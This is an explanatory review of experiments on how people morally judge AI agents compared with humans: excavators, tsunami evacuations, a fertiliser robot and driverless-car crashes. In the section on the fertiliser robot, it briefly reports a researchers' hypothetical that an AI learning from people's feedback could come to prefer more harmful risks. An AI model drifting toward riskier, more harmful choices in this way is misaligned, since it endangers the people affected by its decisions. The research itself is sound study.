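# How people morally judge the actions of AI agents in different situations

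## What does it mean to judge an AI's action, and how is it studied?

Psychologists who study moral judgement ask how people decide that an action was wrong, or that somebody deserves blame for it. Since about 2015, a growing number of them have studied how people judge the actions of AI agents. Moral psychology took shape around humans, other animals and supernatural beings, and *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) treats intelligent machines as a fourth category that the field now has to deal with. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants read short written stories, called vignettes, and rate the actions in them. An AI agent is any AI system, algorithm or robot that a story describes as choosing an action and carrying it out, from a program that screens job applicants to a self-driving car. People often rate the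 same act differently depending on whether a human or an AI agent performs it, and the size and direction of the difference change with the situation.

### The driver and the excavator

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) begins with a simple vignette. A driver digging on a building site digs through a grave without knowing or noticing that it is there. Human remains turn up later. In the other version, an autonomous excavator does the digging and everything else is the same.

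The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human or a machine condition. Participants stayed in that condition for the whole session and read seven or eight stories, so nobody saw both the driver and the excavator. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design. About 150 to 200 people rated each version of each story.

After the grave story, participants who judged the human driver answered ten questions on graded scales. Six were about whether the action was harmful, whether it was intentional, how morally wrong or right it was, whether they liked the driver, whether the driver was responsible for unearthing the grave, and whether they would have done the same. The other four were about whether to hire the driver for a similar position, promote the driver, replace the driver with another person, or replace the driver with a robot or an algorithm. Participants in the machine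 condition answered matching questions about the excavator.

Participants rated the excavator's digging as more harmful and more morally wrong than the driver's. They also liked the driver more and were less inclined to promote the excavator. Surprisingly, they judged the excavator's action to be more intentional, even though both versions of the story state that the digger did not notice the grave. In most of the book's stories, participants judged the human's action to be more intentional. The few exceptions, including this one, all involve accidents or mistakes.

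To show how big these gaps are, Hidalgo and colleagues plot the averages with 99% confidence intervals, and they warn against relying on p-values alone. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups really judged alike. A small gap can have as low a p-value as a large one. In the excavator story, for example, the gap in moral wrongness is visibly smaller than the gap in wanting to replace the agent with another of its kind, yet their p-values are similar.

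The human version serves as a benchmark. If the researchers had asked only about the excavator and the ratings had been harsh, a reader might conclude that people judge machines harshly, when people may dislike anyone digging through a grave. Researchers need the driver's ratings to tell these explanations apart. They also assign participants to the two groups at random, so someone who distrusts technology is as likely to be in one group as in the other. The two groups in the book were also closely matched on age, gender, religion, ethnicity and education.

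Still, the benchmark gives only a relative answer, because a gap between judgments of the driver and the excavator could mean that people are severe with the excavator or that they are lenient with the driver. For accidents, Hidalgo and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that people see a human's accident as misfortune and a machine's as an error. Readers may also imagine different events even when the wording is identical. For example, they may assume that a driver who misses a grave was unlucky but that an excavator that misses one was badly built.

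The comparison is also useful in practice. People might reject a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors do if they judge each of its mistakes more harshly than a doctor's. If they were instead biased in favour of machines, they might adopt a harmful system and be slow to recognise the damage.

### Bad, forbidden, wrong, blameworthy

Researchers have used "moral judgement" to refer to a wide range of measures. Malle (2021) sorts them into four classes in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field.

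| Kind of judgement | Typical question | What people judge | What they take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad was it? | Almost anything, accidents included | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgement | Is it permissible? Should the agent do it? | An intentional action, usually one still to come | The action |
| Wrongness judgement | Was it morally wrong? | An intentional action already performed | The action and the agent's mental states |
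| Blame judgement | How much blame does the agent deserve? | An agent, for a deliberate act or an unintended result | Outcome, causation, intention, reasons, and whether the agent could have prevented it |

The difference between wrongness and blame matters most for what follows. If a man steals bread for his sick wife, many people will call the theft wrong, because he meant to take the bread and broke a norm against theft. But they may blame him little, because blame depends on his reasons and what else he could have done. Malle thinks good reasons probably soften wrongness judgements too, but knew of no direct evidence for this.

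People also blame agents for accidents, depending on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and should have done so. If the driver had a site map with the grave marked on it and never looked, people would blame the driver more, even though the driver still didn't intend the outcome.

Researchers mostly study norm judgements using the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone at a switch can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Throwing the switch is the consequentialist choice because it is based on results. Philosophers call it utilitarian when the aim is the greatest total benefit. Leaving the switch alone is the deontological choice, based on the rule that one must not kill an innocent person, even to save five others.

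Researchers can use this kind of dilemma to check whether "permissible" and "wrong" are opposites. In an experiment that Malle describes, 65% of the participants who were asked about permissibility said that diverting the vehicle was permissible. If the words were opposites, about 35% of the participants who were asked about wrongness should have called it morally wrong, but 49% did. Other researchers, however, have found nearly the same ratings for "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy". Malle replies that those studies asked only about completed actions and put every question on a rating scale, which may have pushed people to treat the words as synonyms. That explanation is plausible, but nobody had yet run the full comparison that would settle it.

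Whether people judge an AI differently from a human can depend on which question they are asked. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 195 undergraduates a trolley story in which either a railway worker or an artificial intelligence program controlled the switch. On a 100-point scale, blame averaged 43.97 for the AI program and 31.63 for the worker. Ratings of wrongness and permissibility showed no reliable difference. Oddly, the students still rated the AI's behaviour as less moral, at 53 against 62. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, makes the broader point that judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character differ in how much weight they give to the agent's mental state and to the outcome of the act.

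The questions about the excavator cover wrongness and harm, but not blame. The closest is the question about responsibility, a word that psychologists have largely stopped using because it is so ambiguous. It can mean causing something, having a duty, or deserving blame. A participant who holds the excavator responsible for unearthing the grave may mean only that the excavator dug it up.

Asking whether an action was morally wrong also doesn't work well for accidents. Malle checked 100 random uses of "morally wrong" in a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. People seem to reserve the phrase for deliberate acts, which may be why ratings of unintentional actions across the stories in *How Humans Judge Machines* cluster near the middle of the scale, "neither wrong nor right".

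### The mind behind the act, and the kind of act

Intention can matter more than outcome when people judge an action. Hidalgo and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose coworker Alice has a severe peanut allergy. In one story, Bob secretly stirs peanut butter into her soup, but she spills it and comes to no harm. In the other, he doesn't know about the allergy and brings her a peanut butter sandwich, which puts her in hospital. Most people would blame Bob in the first story, even though he causes harm only in the second.

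It is less clear what intention means in a machine. One answer is that observers can see a purpose in a machine's action without believing that the machine has intentions like their own. For example, a self-driving car designed to protect its driver at all costs might swerve away from a falling tree and hit a pedestrian. The injury would result from the car pursuing its goal, even though the car was not aiming to injure anyone.

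Psychologists call such readings mind perception, which is how much mind people see in something. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel, and treat both as matters of degree. People might see a chess program as fairly high in agency but without experience, and a newborn baby as nearly the reverse. Seeing agency in something makes it a candidate for blame, while seeing experience in it makes it something that others can wrong. Bonnefon and colleagues call machines "moral agents" only to organise findings about perception. They take no position on whether a machine really has agency, and the excavator experiment doesn't require one either.

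Actions also differ in the kind of moral concern they raise. Moral foundations theory usually lists five: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In a standard example, a car kills a family's dog outside their house. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the dog and eat it, and nobody sees them. It is hard to name a victim, yet many people feel that the family did something wrong. Psychologists attribute that reaction to purity, which covers disgust, degradation and the sacred.

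To find out which foundations a story touches, Hidalgo and colleagues ran a second round of data collection in which they gave people a list of twenty words, four for each foundation, two positive and two negative. The words for harm were "harmful", "violent", "caring" and "protective", and for purity they were "indecent", "obscene", "decent" and "virtuous". People picked the four words that best described the story, in order, and each foundation's share of the picks became its score. The grave story scored about 40% on purity, 25% on fairness and 20% on harm.

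The advantage of the method is that a story can belong to several foundations at once. However, positive and negative words both count toward a score, so a high score shows what a story is about but not whether anyone in it behaved badly. People also had to make four picks from a fixed list, so they may have made some only to reach four. For example, a disturbed grave easily brings purity to mind, but it is much harder to see what is unfair about it.

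### From one story to a book of them

In 2015, Malle and four colleagues made the first comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots, using a dilemma about a runaway mine train. *How Humans Judge Machines* extended the approach to many more situations, including natural disasters, car accidents, offensive advertising, biased hiring, surveillance and job losses. The scenarios in its main chapters are numbered up to 61, and the appendix adds 28, though many are variants of one another. The machine may be a robot, an algorithm or a driverless car, so a result for "machines" in general is an average over rather different things. The book's equations for predicting wrongness from harm and intention exclude the chapters on surveillance and job losses, which use other sets of questions.

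The participants were 5,904 adults living in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each had already taken part in at least 500 studies and had an approval rating of 90% or more. To catch careless readers, the researchers included a long question about technology and employment that hid an instruction to pick the third option and write the word "algorithm". They discarded the data of everyone who didn't follow it.

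Participants in the machine condition read seven or eight stories about machines in a row, most of them about something going wrong. Afterwards, more people in this group than in the human group said they were worried about AI. Hidalgo and colleagues expected this, and put the general questions about AI last so that those questions could not influence the ratings. But if the stories can shift attitudes to AI, the earlier ones may also have influenced the ratings of the later ones. The study also used written stories and an online American sample, so its results may not apply to other settings or populations.

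This research describes how people judge AI agents. Hidalgo and colleagues call their work "strictly positive", which in philosophy and economics means that it concerns how things are, as opposed to normative work on how they should be. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Hidalgo (2021) again presented the findings as laws about how people judge machines, not as rules for how machines should behave. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithms even when they are more accurate than humans, shows why the distinction is needed. Experiments can establish that people have this tendency, but more ratings will not settle whether they should resist it or act on it. Hidalgo and colleagues think the ratings can direct the ethical argument towards reactions that people actually have.

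## How do people judge an AI that takes a risk?

Risky decisions are hard to judge because a sensible choice can end in disaster and a reckless one can turn out well. In an experiment, researchers can keep the decision the same and change only the outcome, then compare how people judge an AI and a human with the same outcome.

### The tsunami

Hidalgo and colleagues did this with a story about a large tsunami approaching a coastal town of 10,000 people. Either a politician or an algorithm is responsible for the town's safety and has two options. The safe option saves half of the town for certain. The risky option is to try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. If a failed evacuation saves nobody, the two options save the same number of people on average:

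- Safe choice: 1 × 5,000 = 5,000
- Gamble: (0.5 × 10,000) + (0.5 × 0) = 5,000

If the gamble fails in the story, "a large number of people die". This is vague enough that a reader could imagine some survivors, which would make the gamble the better bet. But readers of both versions could imagine that, so it shouldn't make them judge the politician and the algorithm differently.

The story has three endings: the gamble fails, the gamble succeeds, or the decision-maker takes the safe option. With two agents, that makes six versions, and each participant read only one.

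When the gamble failed, people rated the politician much more favourably than the algorithm, although the disaster was the same. They liked the politician more, thought the politician's decision more morally correct, and rated the algorithm's action as more harmful. People who read about the politician were also more likely to say they would have done the same thing.

People also judged the politician much more favorably than the algorithm when the gamble succeeded and everyone survived. They again liked the politician more and thought the decision more morally correct, and they were more willing to hire or promote him or her. When the politician and the algorithm made the safe choice, the gap almost disappeared. People rated them equally on harm and morality and were about equally willing to hire or promote them.

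| Rating | Gamble fails | Gamble succeeds | Safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | Politician higher | Politician higher | Alike |
| Moral correctness | Politician higher | Politician higher | Alike |
| Intention | Alike | Politician higher | Politician higher |

People can't be favouring the politician simply because they see more intention in what a human does. When the gamble failed, they judged the politician more favourably than the AI, even though they rated the two as similarly intentional. For the safe choice, the intention ratings differed but the moral ratings were similar.

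Hidalgo and colleagues got similar results with two other disasters. In one, a forest fire threatens two towns of about 100,000 people each. Building one firewall would certainly save one town, while trying to build two gives a 50% chance of saving both and a 50% chance of losing both. In the other, a hurricane is approaching two cities of 500,000 people each, and the choice is between evacuating one city for certain and trying to evacuate both, with the same odds. The safe choice is grimmer here because it means giving up a whole town or city. Both options again save the same number of people on average, 100,000 in the fire and 500,000 in the hurricane. Since all the stories use even odds, they can't show whether people would accept an algorithm that took a clearly favourable gamble, such as a 90% chance of saving everyone.

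### Losing confidence after an error

Hidalgo and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that people quickly lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them err. The main evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies on how people choose between human and statistical forecasts.

In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and then saw the true results, a third saw the results for both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. They earned $1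 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

The model's forecasts beat the humans' in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to driving. Someone who picks a slow route to work will usually shrug it off, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same mistake. Hidalgo concludes from these studies that machines need to be transparent, but that transparency may turn people against them.

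One possible reason is that people expect too much of algorithms. According to earlier research summarised in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often expect algorithms to be nearly perfect and then lose trust in them after even a minor error, but more readily excuse the same mistake in a human.

People do not always avoid algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting and making estimates from an image.

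Newer evidence on AI advisors partly supports both findings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, either the language model GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers assigned each advisor an answer to argue for and showed participants the correct answer after each discussion. When the advisor disagreed with them on the first question, participants switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50%.

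By the last question, the advisor's record mattered a lot for the AI and hardly at all for the human. People accepted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, but only 55% of the time if it had been right on two. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. An AI that had been wrong twice was therefore still about as persuasive as a human with a perfect record. In Dietvorst and colleagues' research, by contrast, participants often abandoned a model that had outperformed them.

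The gap may have come partly from how well the advisors argued rather than from what people believe about AI. The researchers called both kinds of advisor simply "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. The AI's messages were also about four times as long.

People also have to find out about an error before they can react to it. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, after an AI had been wrong four times in a row, it persuaded 21% of participants on the last question if they had seen the correct answers along the way, and 48% if they had not.

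Many people reject an AI's correct advice even when they can see the right answer for themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point on problems of this kind. The public rejected correct AI advice 45.1% of the time and the West Point group 44.4%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These rates do not show that people would have taken the same advice from a human.

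Lost confidence fits the tsunami results when the gamble failed, at least on questions about competence. It fits the moral ratings less well, because someone can stop trusting a GPS without thinking it did anything immoral. It does not explain the results when the gamble succeeded, because people still rated the algorithm below the politician even though it had evacuated the whole town and made no error.

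This explanation could still hold if people distrust algorithms in uncertain situations even before anything goes wrong. That would also explain why the gap nearly vanishes for the safe choice, which leaves nothing to chance. But such distrust is hard to reconcile with Logg and colleagues' forecasting results, or with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to use the model before they had seen it perform. Perhaps people react differently when lives are at stake, but the tsunami experiment doesn't test this because lives are at stake in every version.

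### Credit for trying

Hidalgo and colleagues' other explanation is that people use different mental models for humans and machines. In their book, they write that people may expect "machines to be rational and people to be human". People expect a politician to care about every citizen, so an attempt to save everyone looks right even if it fails. When a machine's attempt fails, people see a defective system that reached the limits of its abilities.

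This explanation accounts better for the successful gamble. If people give the politician credit for trying to save everyone, they should also do so when the attempt works. They also rated the politician's action as more intentional than the algorithm's in that case, which fits with seeing it as a deliberate good deed. The idea of a defective system doesn't explain the gap after a success, because the algorithm did its job perfectly. The gap is therefore more likely to come from extra credit for the politician than from a penalty for the algorithm. It also fits poorly with Hidalgo and colleagues' broader claim that people judge machines by outcomes, because the algorithm achieved the best possible outcome.

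Both options save 5,000 people on average, so an agent that cared only about the expected number of survivors would have no preference between them. If people rate the algorithm lower for gambling because they expect it to be rational, they must take "rational" to mean something like "cautious".

The ratings of the safe choice are harder to explain this way. If people expect a politician to try to save everyone but expect a machine to calculate, they should judge a politician who gives up on 5,000 people more harshly than an algorithm that does the same. But they rated the two alike. People may praise politicians for gambling to save everyone without requiring it of them, much as they admire heroism without thinking it compulsory. That would reconcile the explanation with the ratings, but participants were not asked what they thought the politician or the algorithm was trying to do.

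The idea that people give the human credit for trying is still the better explanation of the two, since it accounts for both gambles. It could also be tested, because if people favour the human for having a good motive, that advantage should shrink or disappear when the motive is less admirable.

### The robot and the fertiliser

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a story close to the case of an AI taking a risk. Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield. The fertiliser pollutes the groundwater, which Jarvis knows in only some versions of the story. In a dry season the pollution is severe and many people nearby become seriously ill, while in a rainy season the water dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

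Depending on the version of the story, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions". Stuart and Kneer included the company because people routinely blame companies even though a company has no mind in the ordinary sense. Combining the three agents with two states of knowledge and two outcomes gave twelve versions, and each of the 513 American participants read one. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it.

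Whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect. Leaving aside the variation that other factors explain, knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% in blame. The type of agent made no reliable difference to wrongness and accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame.

Participants also attributed similar mental states to all three agents. When the story said that the agent knew about the pollution, they agreed that it knew, whether it was the robot Jarvis, the employee or the company. They may not have meant this literally. They tended to disagree that any of the agents wanted to pollute the water, but less firmly when the agent had known what the fertiliser would do.

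When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than they blamed a robot that had done the same thing in a rainy season and harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer call this second result the inverse outcome effect, because people usually blame a human more when the outcome is bad.

There is good evidence that the outcome changed blame differently for robots than for employees and companies (p < .001). The evidence is weaker for the more surprising claim that harm lowers the blame a robot gets. That result only just met the usual .05 cut-off when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and missed it when the robot did not know (p = .078).

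The effect also did not reappear in a follow-up. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 participants about a robot that uses the fertiliser despite knowing of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Whether people then fell ill made no reliable difference to how much participants blamed the robot (p = .418). Participants did blame it less if it had no concept of pollution or human health and no understanding of other minds. The experiment did not include a human agent, so it does not test whether participants would again have blamed a human more for the same harm.

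Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation for the inverse effect, if it is real, is that harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. Blaming the robot could let that person off, so people play down the robot's guilt. When nobody is hurt, there is nobody to compensate or punish, so blaming the robot has no downside. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer also suggested that people use blame to teach. After a near miss, people want the robot to behave better next time, but after real harm they want to correct the human behind it. A related suggestion was that people punish to deter others, and unplugging a robot will not deter other robots.

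A more recent experiment, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), found that after a bad moral outcome, people held a human more responsible if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This fits the idea that people look for a responsible human, but it is indirect support at best, since they could hold the human more responsible simply because an AI teammate seems less autonomous.

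Stuart and Kneer warn that if people blame an AI less when it does more harm, an AI that learns from their verbal feedback could learn to prefer the more harmful risks. The effect is fragile, so this is more a reason to repeat the experiment than for alarm.

### Why the results conflict

When a risky decision about a tsunami turns out badly, people judge an algorithm more harshly than a politician. But they blame a robot less than an employee when a risky use of fertiliser makes people ill. Conflicting results like these are common in the field, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that whether people judge machines or humans more harshly depends on the comparison.

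The two experiments may conflict partly because they asked different questions. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the robot less than the employee, while the tsunami experiment did not ask about blame. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because both experiments asked about wrongness and still got different results. People thought the algorithm's failed rescue was less morally correct than the politician's, but they thought the robot's pollution was about as wrong as the employee's. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, got a result similar to the one for the fertiliser. Their participants rated a pilot's bombing of surrendering soldiers about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

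Motive is a more promising explanation for the difference. The politician gambles to save lives, whereas the employee pollutes the water to grow more potatoes, and the pilot commits a war crime. People may favour the human politician over the AI because they give the politician credit for trying to do the right thing. The employee and the human pilot earn no such credit, which would explain why people did not judge their actions to be less wrong than the AI's.

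The source of the harm differs too. The tsunami kills the townspeople, and the politician or algorithm merely fails to save them, but Jarvis puts the fertiliser on the fields. If people look for a human to hold responsible for harm, the fertiliser story also gives them an obvious candidate in Shill & Co., which owns the farm. The tsunami story mentions nobody who built the algorithm or put it in charge.

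In medicine, the person who decides whether to follow an AI's advice is usually a doctor. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, participants judge a doctor whose patient, a woman with ovarian cancer, comes to harm after chemotherapy. A hospital AI had recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Following the AI's advice can count in the doctor's favour. Experiments like this show how people judge a human who takes a risk on an AI's advice, but people may judge an AI that takes the risk itself quite differently.

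Finally, the two machines differ considerably. The tsunami story has a nameless "algorithm" in a job that people associate with elected politicians. Jarvis has a name, a body and the power to make decisions, and the human in the comparison is an ordinary employee. Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time, such as adding a blame question to the tsunami story or having Jarvis use the fertiliser to relieve a famine.

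## Is an AI or a human driver blamed more for an accident?

Whether people judge a human driver or a driverless car more harshly for an accident depends on what went wrong and on whether a human and a machine were sharing the driving. People often judge the two differently even though the driver in most accidents isn't trying to do anything admirable, so credit for good motives can't be the only reason for the difference.

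### A pedestrian, a dog and a falling tree

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote four accident stories about either a driver or a driverless car working for a supermarket chain. In two, a pedestrian or a dog runs in front of the vehicle on a sunny day and gets hurt. In the other two, the vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree in cold, windy weather, goes out of control, and injures a pedestrian or a dog on the pavement.

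People liked the human driver more than the driverless car, thought the driver's action was more morally correct, and were more likely to say they would have done the same. The last answer is hard to interpret, because people can imagine being the driver but not the car. They also rated the accidents as slightly more harmful when the car was driverless, and this gap was largest when the car swerved and injured a pedestrian.

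As with the excavator, people saw the machine's action as slightly more intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues again suspect that people were being lenient towards the human. Or people may assume that a driverless car does only what its program tells it to do, so even an accident looks planned.

People may blame a driverless car for bad luck because they imagine the person inside having more control. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a paper summarised by PAVE, an organisation for public education about automated vehicles, looked at accidents in which the driverless car was not at fault. People especially noticed that the person inside had no control of the car, and they spontaneously imagined what would have happened if that person had had more. When people read about a human driver, they have less reason to imagine someone else at the wheel.

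### When the human and the machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, got what looks like the opposite result. They studied cars that a human and a machine control together. One drives, while the other watches and should step in if the first makes a mistake. In Tesla's Autopilot the machine drives and the human watches, while in Toyota's Guardian the roles are reversed.

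The researchers used two kinds of crash, both of which kill a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the main driver correctly stays in lane, but the second driver swerves into the next lane and hits someone there, so only the second driver has made a mistake. In a "missed intervention", the main driver keeps going towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both drivers have made a mistake.

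In the first of five studies, 786 people in the United States each read about one type of car and both kinds of crash. Some read about imaginary cars with two human drivers or two machine drivers. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both out of 100. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whichever driver had swerved. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the averages as 87 for a human who swerved and 84 for a machine that did. The results were quite different when both drivers had made a mistake:

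| Main driver and second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

People judged a machine less harshly when it shared the car with a human, but they did not do the same for a human sharing with a machine. The second study, with 779 participants, added cars with only one driver for comparison. When the only driver hit a pedestrian, humans and machines both scored about 76. In a shared car, the machine's rating fell to 49 or 60, depending on its role, while the human's fell only to 73 or 70.

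The size of this gap varied widely. The human scored about 17 points more than the machine in the first two studies, but only 3.6 points more in a third, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In the last two studies, participants read about the missed interventions in realistic news articles and rated only blame. The gap was 10.7 points among 375 Mechanical Turk users and 2.6 among 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population. Since these two studies had the same set-up, much of the difference probably comes from who took part.

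Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off when a human driver has also made a mistake, and that manufacturers will then have too little pressure to improve their cars, so they suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. But a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for this worry, especially as people in the representative sample still rated the blame of the car or its maker at about 66 out of 100.

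It is also unclear why the gap exists. People rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they didn't blame the machine less because they thought it was a worse driver. The results fit the suggestion from the fertiliser experiments that people look for a human to hold responsible, since a shared car always has a human in it.

People may even blame the human driver for a crash the driver could hardly have prevented. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. This finding fits poorly with the view that blame depends on what an agent could have prevented. Beckers and colleagues explain that drivers are less able to avoid these crashes because people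 are bad at staying alert while they supervise a machine, and when the automation fails they may not have time to work out what is happening and take over.

Other studies in which a human and a machine both contribute to harm don't show the same leniency towards the machine. The Society for Risk Analysis describes a study of partly automated cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story a human and a machine acted independently, and either might break a norm. People blamed an agent more if it broke a norm, and the increase was similar for humans and machines. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless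 of which was the machine.

Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the human more than the machine in a shared car, even when the machine was supervising the human. The human's role as supervisor therefore doesn't fully explain why these results differ from those of Meier and colleagues, whose agents act independently. Sample size may be part of the explanation, since three studies with 628 people in total could easily miss a gap as small as 2.6 points.

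### Misfortune, error and the lone driver

Hidalgo and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict those of Awad and colleagues, because the accidents have different causes. On this view, people forgive a human driver when an accident is caused by bad luck, such as a dog running into the road or a falling tree, but not when it is caused by the drivers' mistakes, as in a missed intervention.

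The distinction is sensible, but it can't be the whole explanation. If error turned people against the human, they should also blame a human more than a machine when only one driver makes a mistake, but Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the two about equally in that case. The experiments also differ in other ways. Hidalgo and colleagues did not ask about blame, and each of their participants judged a single driver, while Awad and colleagues' participants usually judged two drivers in the same car.

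A better test is to have a lone driver make a mistake, as *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) did in two studies. In the first, 198 people each read six stories in which a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed, in a simple or complex driving situation. The second study, with 317 people and five stories each, added novel situations, which a driver would rarely meet and could not have trained for.

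The researchers expected people to make allowances for what each kind of driver finds hard. A machine is better suited to reacting quickly when a drunk person leaps into the road, while a human is better at improvising when the only way past a stationary vehicle is to cross the central line illegally. People did blame drivers less in harder situations. In the second study, average blame per story was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. But in both studies, people blamed the machine slightly more than the human overall. In the second study they did so even in novel situations, though the difference was inconclusive in simple ones.

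Participants in the second study thought a machine was more likely than a human to make a mistake, so higher expectations of the machine's driving don't seem to explain why people blamed it more. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that machines can meet it. The evidence for this is slight, since trust in driverless cars predicted more blame but explained less than 3% of the variation.

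People may blame a machine more for an accident if it is called autonomous. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents in 24 settings, such as a car factory where a machine carrying a metal rod impales a worker's shoulder. Some versions called the machine an "autonomous robot" and others called it a "machine". In two studies with 145 and 143 participants, people blamed the robot more, by 0.29 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and saw more agency in it. In a third study, people blamed a military robot more for a civilian's death if it was more sophisticated. These studies help to explain why people blame a driverless car at all, but not why they might blame it more than a human driver, because none of them compared a machine with a human doing the same thing.

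### What people assume when the story doesn't say

Many accident stories leave out information readers need to assign blame. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, tested how much this matters with 2,647 people from several countries. In their story, either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car collides with another car at a busy junction and injures that car's driver, and the cause is deliberately left unclear. With only this information, people blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver, at 64.0 against 59.8 out of 100.

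Participants then learned whether the taxi driver or self-driving car had wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. The researchers varied each of these details at random. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference in blame between the human and the car disappeared.

This fits the idea, raised by the excavator story, that readers picture an unlucky human but a badly built machine. They may do the same with Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, which don't say how fast the vehicle was going or whether it could have stopped in time. However, not all of the added details were natural. One was evidence that the crash was intentional, and it is much harder to say what it means for a car to want to crash than to picture a taxi driver who wants to. This evidence raised blame by about 12 points for the human and only 6 for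 the car.

People also gave more blame to the other parties when the car was self-driving. They gave its company 68 points for blame, compared with 35 for the taxi driver's company. The car's programmer got 71 and its manufacturer 66, while the taxi driver's driving instructor got 21. Even the injured person got more blame after a collision with the self-driving car (26) than after one with the taxi driver (21). Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the car heavily without blaming anyone else less.

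What people think a driver should foresee can also affect whether they blame the human or the car more. Stojilović and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people blamed a driverless car more than a human in five of six accidents. In the sixth, a car passing a stopped bus hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. People blamed the human more, perhaps because they thought only a human would have realised that a stopped bus means people may be about to cross.

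### Crossing the line on purpose

Drivers sometimes deliberately take a risk, such as crossing the centre line to get around an obstacle. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, gave British participants nine stories of this kind. Either an autonomous system or a professional driver drove the vehicle, and both had "an impeccable safety record". In an experiment with 129 people, the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British law allows if it is safe. In another with 152 people, it crossed solid double lines, which the researchers presented as illegal. The manoeuvre ended in either a minor collision or a near miss.

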